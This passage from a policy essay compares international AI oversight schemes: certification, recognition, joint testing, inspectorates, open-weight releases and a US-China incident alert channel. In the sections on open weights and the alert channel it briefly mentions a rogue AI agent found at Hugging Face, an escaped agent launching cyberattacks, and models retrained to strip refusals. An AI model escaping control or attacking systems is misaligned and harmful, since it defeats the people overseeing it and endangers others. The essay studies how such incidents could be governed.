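Certification puts pressure on a country that needs to trade with the other members. It would work less well against the United States or China, because many countries depend on American or Chinese chips, models or cloud services. If Switzerland banned American AI, Swiss companies would probably suffer more than American ones. Switzerland made a similar calculation when it kept accepting European medical devices after the EU stopped recognising Swiss ones.

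An inspectorate can identify a problem without being able to solve it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and expelled inspectors in 2002. Other governments never found a lasting remedy, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding.

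If a model's weights are public, the allies can test it jointly without the cooperation of the developer's government. They could test a closed model through customer accounts, but they would learn little about the developer's process. Recognition would not apply, and each host regulator would return to testing the product itself.

#### A weak regulator

Of the proposals, certification best suits a country whose regulator means well but lacks staff. Auditors can identify what is missing, and other members can help supply it. Diplomats might protect an ally from a bad result, so the organisation should publish its findings and let auditors from several countries sign them.

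Recognition is the most vulnerable to weak regulators, because a developer could move its testing to the most lenient country and use the result everywhere. Under joint tests, a small country's staff could work beside British or Japanese specialists and later question the specialists' conclusions. An inspectorate would rely less on the local regulator's skill, because its own staff would do the checking.

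#### Open weights

If one country lets a developer publish dangerous weights, people everywhere can download them. Neither an import ban nor the EU's power to recall a model can remove the downloaded copies.

Joint testers would usually get a model's weights only after release. A recognised evaluation would remain accurate for those exact weights, but it would not be reliable for a version that someone had retrained to remove the refusals. Only an authority that can examine a model beforehand and delay its publication can prevent a release. Of the proposals, the treaty with power to pause development comes closest to creating such an authority, and it is probably the hardest to get governments to sign.

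### Secrets, delay and control by leading states

Developers may fear that foreign inspectors will steal their weights or methods. Switching off logging, as the EU rules allow, protects the test questions but removes a record that could reveal theft. Under those rules, experts must keep information confidential and follow security procedures, and developers can object to an expert who lacks independence or the required expertise. Inspectors could also work on site or run tests inside secure hardware. Certification reduces the risk further because the international auditors mostly examine the regulator, which can keep the developer's most sensitive files in its own country.

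International procedures can also be too slow for AI. Three months after the EU's first formal requests, the Commission was still asking for information, and developers had since released new models. But the test of Kimi K3 showed that joint work is not always slow. A treaty could establish the duty to allow tests and let specialists choose the tests and update them without new negotiations. It would also need a power like the EU's to keep a model off the market during an investigation.

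Smaller countries have reason to worry that the leading states will control the system. In a statement on the international network, NIST (2026) said its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Just Security proposes joint tests but also calls for degrading China's AI developers, which would make it difficult to present the tests as neutral. Smaller countries can repeat tests of open-weight models themselves, but for closed models they would need seats on the testing teams and a real say in choosing the tests.

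Countries sometimes accept rules that a small group has written. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that many countries outside the group see the standards as being in their own interest. Countries that fall short can also be put on the task force's "grey list", and Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country was listed.

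### Rivals and the US-China alert channel

Such pressure works poorly on the strongest states, which may also suspect each other of cheating. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that some states may refuse to join an agreement on AI development because they fear others will secretly break it, and suggests offering members access to advanced AI or computing power. That could attract a middle-sized country, but the United States and China already have both, and the US government is trying to keep its best chips from China.

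The two governments nevertheless agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use almost the same wording, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". By 12 November, they were developing a direct alert channel for serious incidents involving either country's models and planned to exchange best practices for testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

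The published wording does not provide for verification. Neither side gains a right to test the other's models, visit its laboratories or check whether an alert is complete. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

A government may also delay an embarrassing alert. In April 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. A hacked company abroad may notice a rogue AI agent, as Hugging Face did, but outsiders might have no way to detect an incident that stays inside a Chinese or American laboratory.

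The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking an escaped agent's cyberattack for a deliberate attack by the other. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cyber security, despite the mistrust. Former American officials also told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about America in the same way, so both sides have a selfish reason to continue the talks.

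The planned exchange of testing practices could become a first, modest form of verification. Both governments could run the same tests on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, then compare the results. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or let in inspectors, and each could repeat any test whose result it doubted.
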